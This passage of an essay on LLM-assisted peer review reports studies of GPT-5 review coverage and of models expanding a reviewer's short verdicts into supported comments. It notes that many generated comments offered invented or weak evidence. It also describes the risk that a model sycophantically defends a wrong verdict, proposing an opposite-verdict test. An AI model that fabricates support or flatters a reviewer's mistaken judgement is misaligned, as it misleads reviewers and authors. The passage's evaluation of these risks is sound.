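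Fichtl and colleagues offer better evidence from a stronger model. GPT-5's reviews contained 46% of the human criticisms that another model had classed as essential, compared with 22% for Llama 4 Scout and 26% for Qwen3. GPT-5 also made a median of 36 points per review, against 11 for people. After the researchers adjusted for this, it covered the other reviewers' criticisms about as well as a human reviewer did. Some of those criticisms may repeat what the papers' authors had said, but probably not most, because the human reviewers in the 2024 study rarely did this. GPT-5 can therefore find some serious problems that a paper doesn't mention, but it also raises many other points that a person has to check.

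### When a person supplies the judgement

If models are better at writing than at judging, a reviewer could make the judgement and leave the writing to the model. Lu, Qu and Gurevych (2026) tested this division of labour in *Judgment-Grounded Expansion for Peer Review Generation*. The reviewer types a short claim, such as that the paper's novelty is good. The model looks for several angles on the claim and writes a comment for each, with support from the paper. The reviewer then accepts a comment, asks for changes or rejects them all.

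This task resembles extending a text, except that the supplied text is a verdict and the reasons for it are in the paper under review. A good expansion adds those reasons instead of repeating the verdict at greater length.

Six doctoral students reviewed 14 papers with the system, which used GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, to write the comments. The students' claims averaged 17.5 words. They accepted a comment at once in 72.8% of 81 cases and after changes in another 11.1%. They preferred this method to writing from scratch, but found some comments too wordy. They felt responsible for the result because the judgements were their own. The acceptance rates show that the comments suited the students, but don't show whether the evidence was sound.

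Lu and colleagues tested the evidence more directly in a larger simulation. They had 12 open models write review comments from only a topic and a verdict in a real review, for example that the evaluation is a weakness. Another model, o3-mini, checked whether the evidence in each comment was real and sufficient. Of the comments that had passed earlier checks on topic and level of detail, 44% to 66% passed this one, depending on which model wrote them. So the models often added support, but a third or more of the comments that reached this check offered evidence that was invented or too weak. The checker is imperfect, since it agreed with each of two human evaluators 72% of the time.

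Two comments on a paper about answering shoppers' questions with data from several countries show the difference between supporting a verdict and just adding words to it. Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, wrote that the evaluation "is not comprehensive", which only rephrases the verdict it was given. Qwen3-32B wrote that the paper should have examined how translation errors affect the results. This comment is specific to the paper and identifies an analysis the authors could add, although it doesn't show that translation errors mattered.

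Supplying a judgement did not improve the reviews by itself. An LLM judge compared the expanded reviews with reviews that the same models had written unaided. On depth of analysis, the first drafts won about 42% of comparisons and lost about 54%. The researchers then replaced each comment that had failed a check if a revised version passed every check. After that, the expanded reviews won about 53% and lost about 42%. The improvement came from checking and revising. Part of the checking relied on the human review that the model was trying to match, so in practice the reviewer would have to do that work.

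The method helps prevent restatement because the reviewer, rather than the model, decides what is worth saying. The main points will come from the paper's limitations section only if the reviewer takes them from there. Three reviewers who start from their own judgements should also produce more varied reviews than three who send the paper to the same model, though Lu and colleagues didn't test this.

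The main risk is that the model will support a bad judgement as readily as a good one, and sycophancy would be most harmful here. A reviewer who wrongly believes that the drug D trial had no placebo group might receive a fluent paragraph on why that matters. One way to test for this is to give the model the opposite verdict on the same paper. If it defends "the evaluation is strong" and "the evaluation is weak" equally well, its support is little help in deciding between them.

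The method also suits reviewers who have already made up their minds. In the user study, about a quarter of the rejected cases, only three or so, began with a hedged claim or a question. A reviewer who isn't sure whether 40 older people are enough needs an analysis and not an expansion. Fichtl and colleagues suggest that reviewers form their own assessment before reading a model's criticisms, and then use those criticisms as a list of possible omissions to check. Doing this before using a model to expand anything would give a reviewer more judgements to choose from and a better idea of which ones the paper supports.
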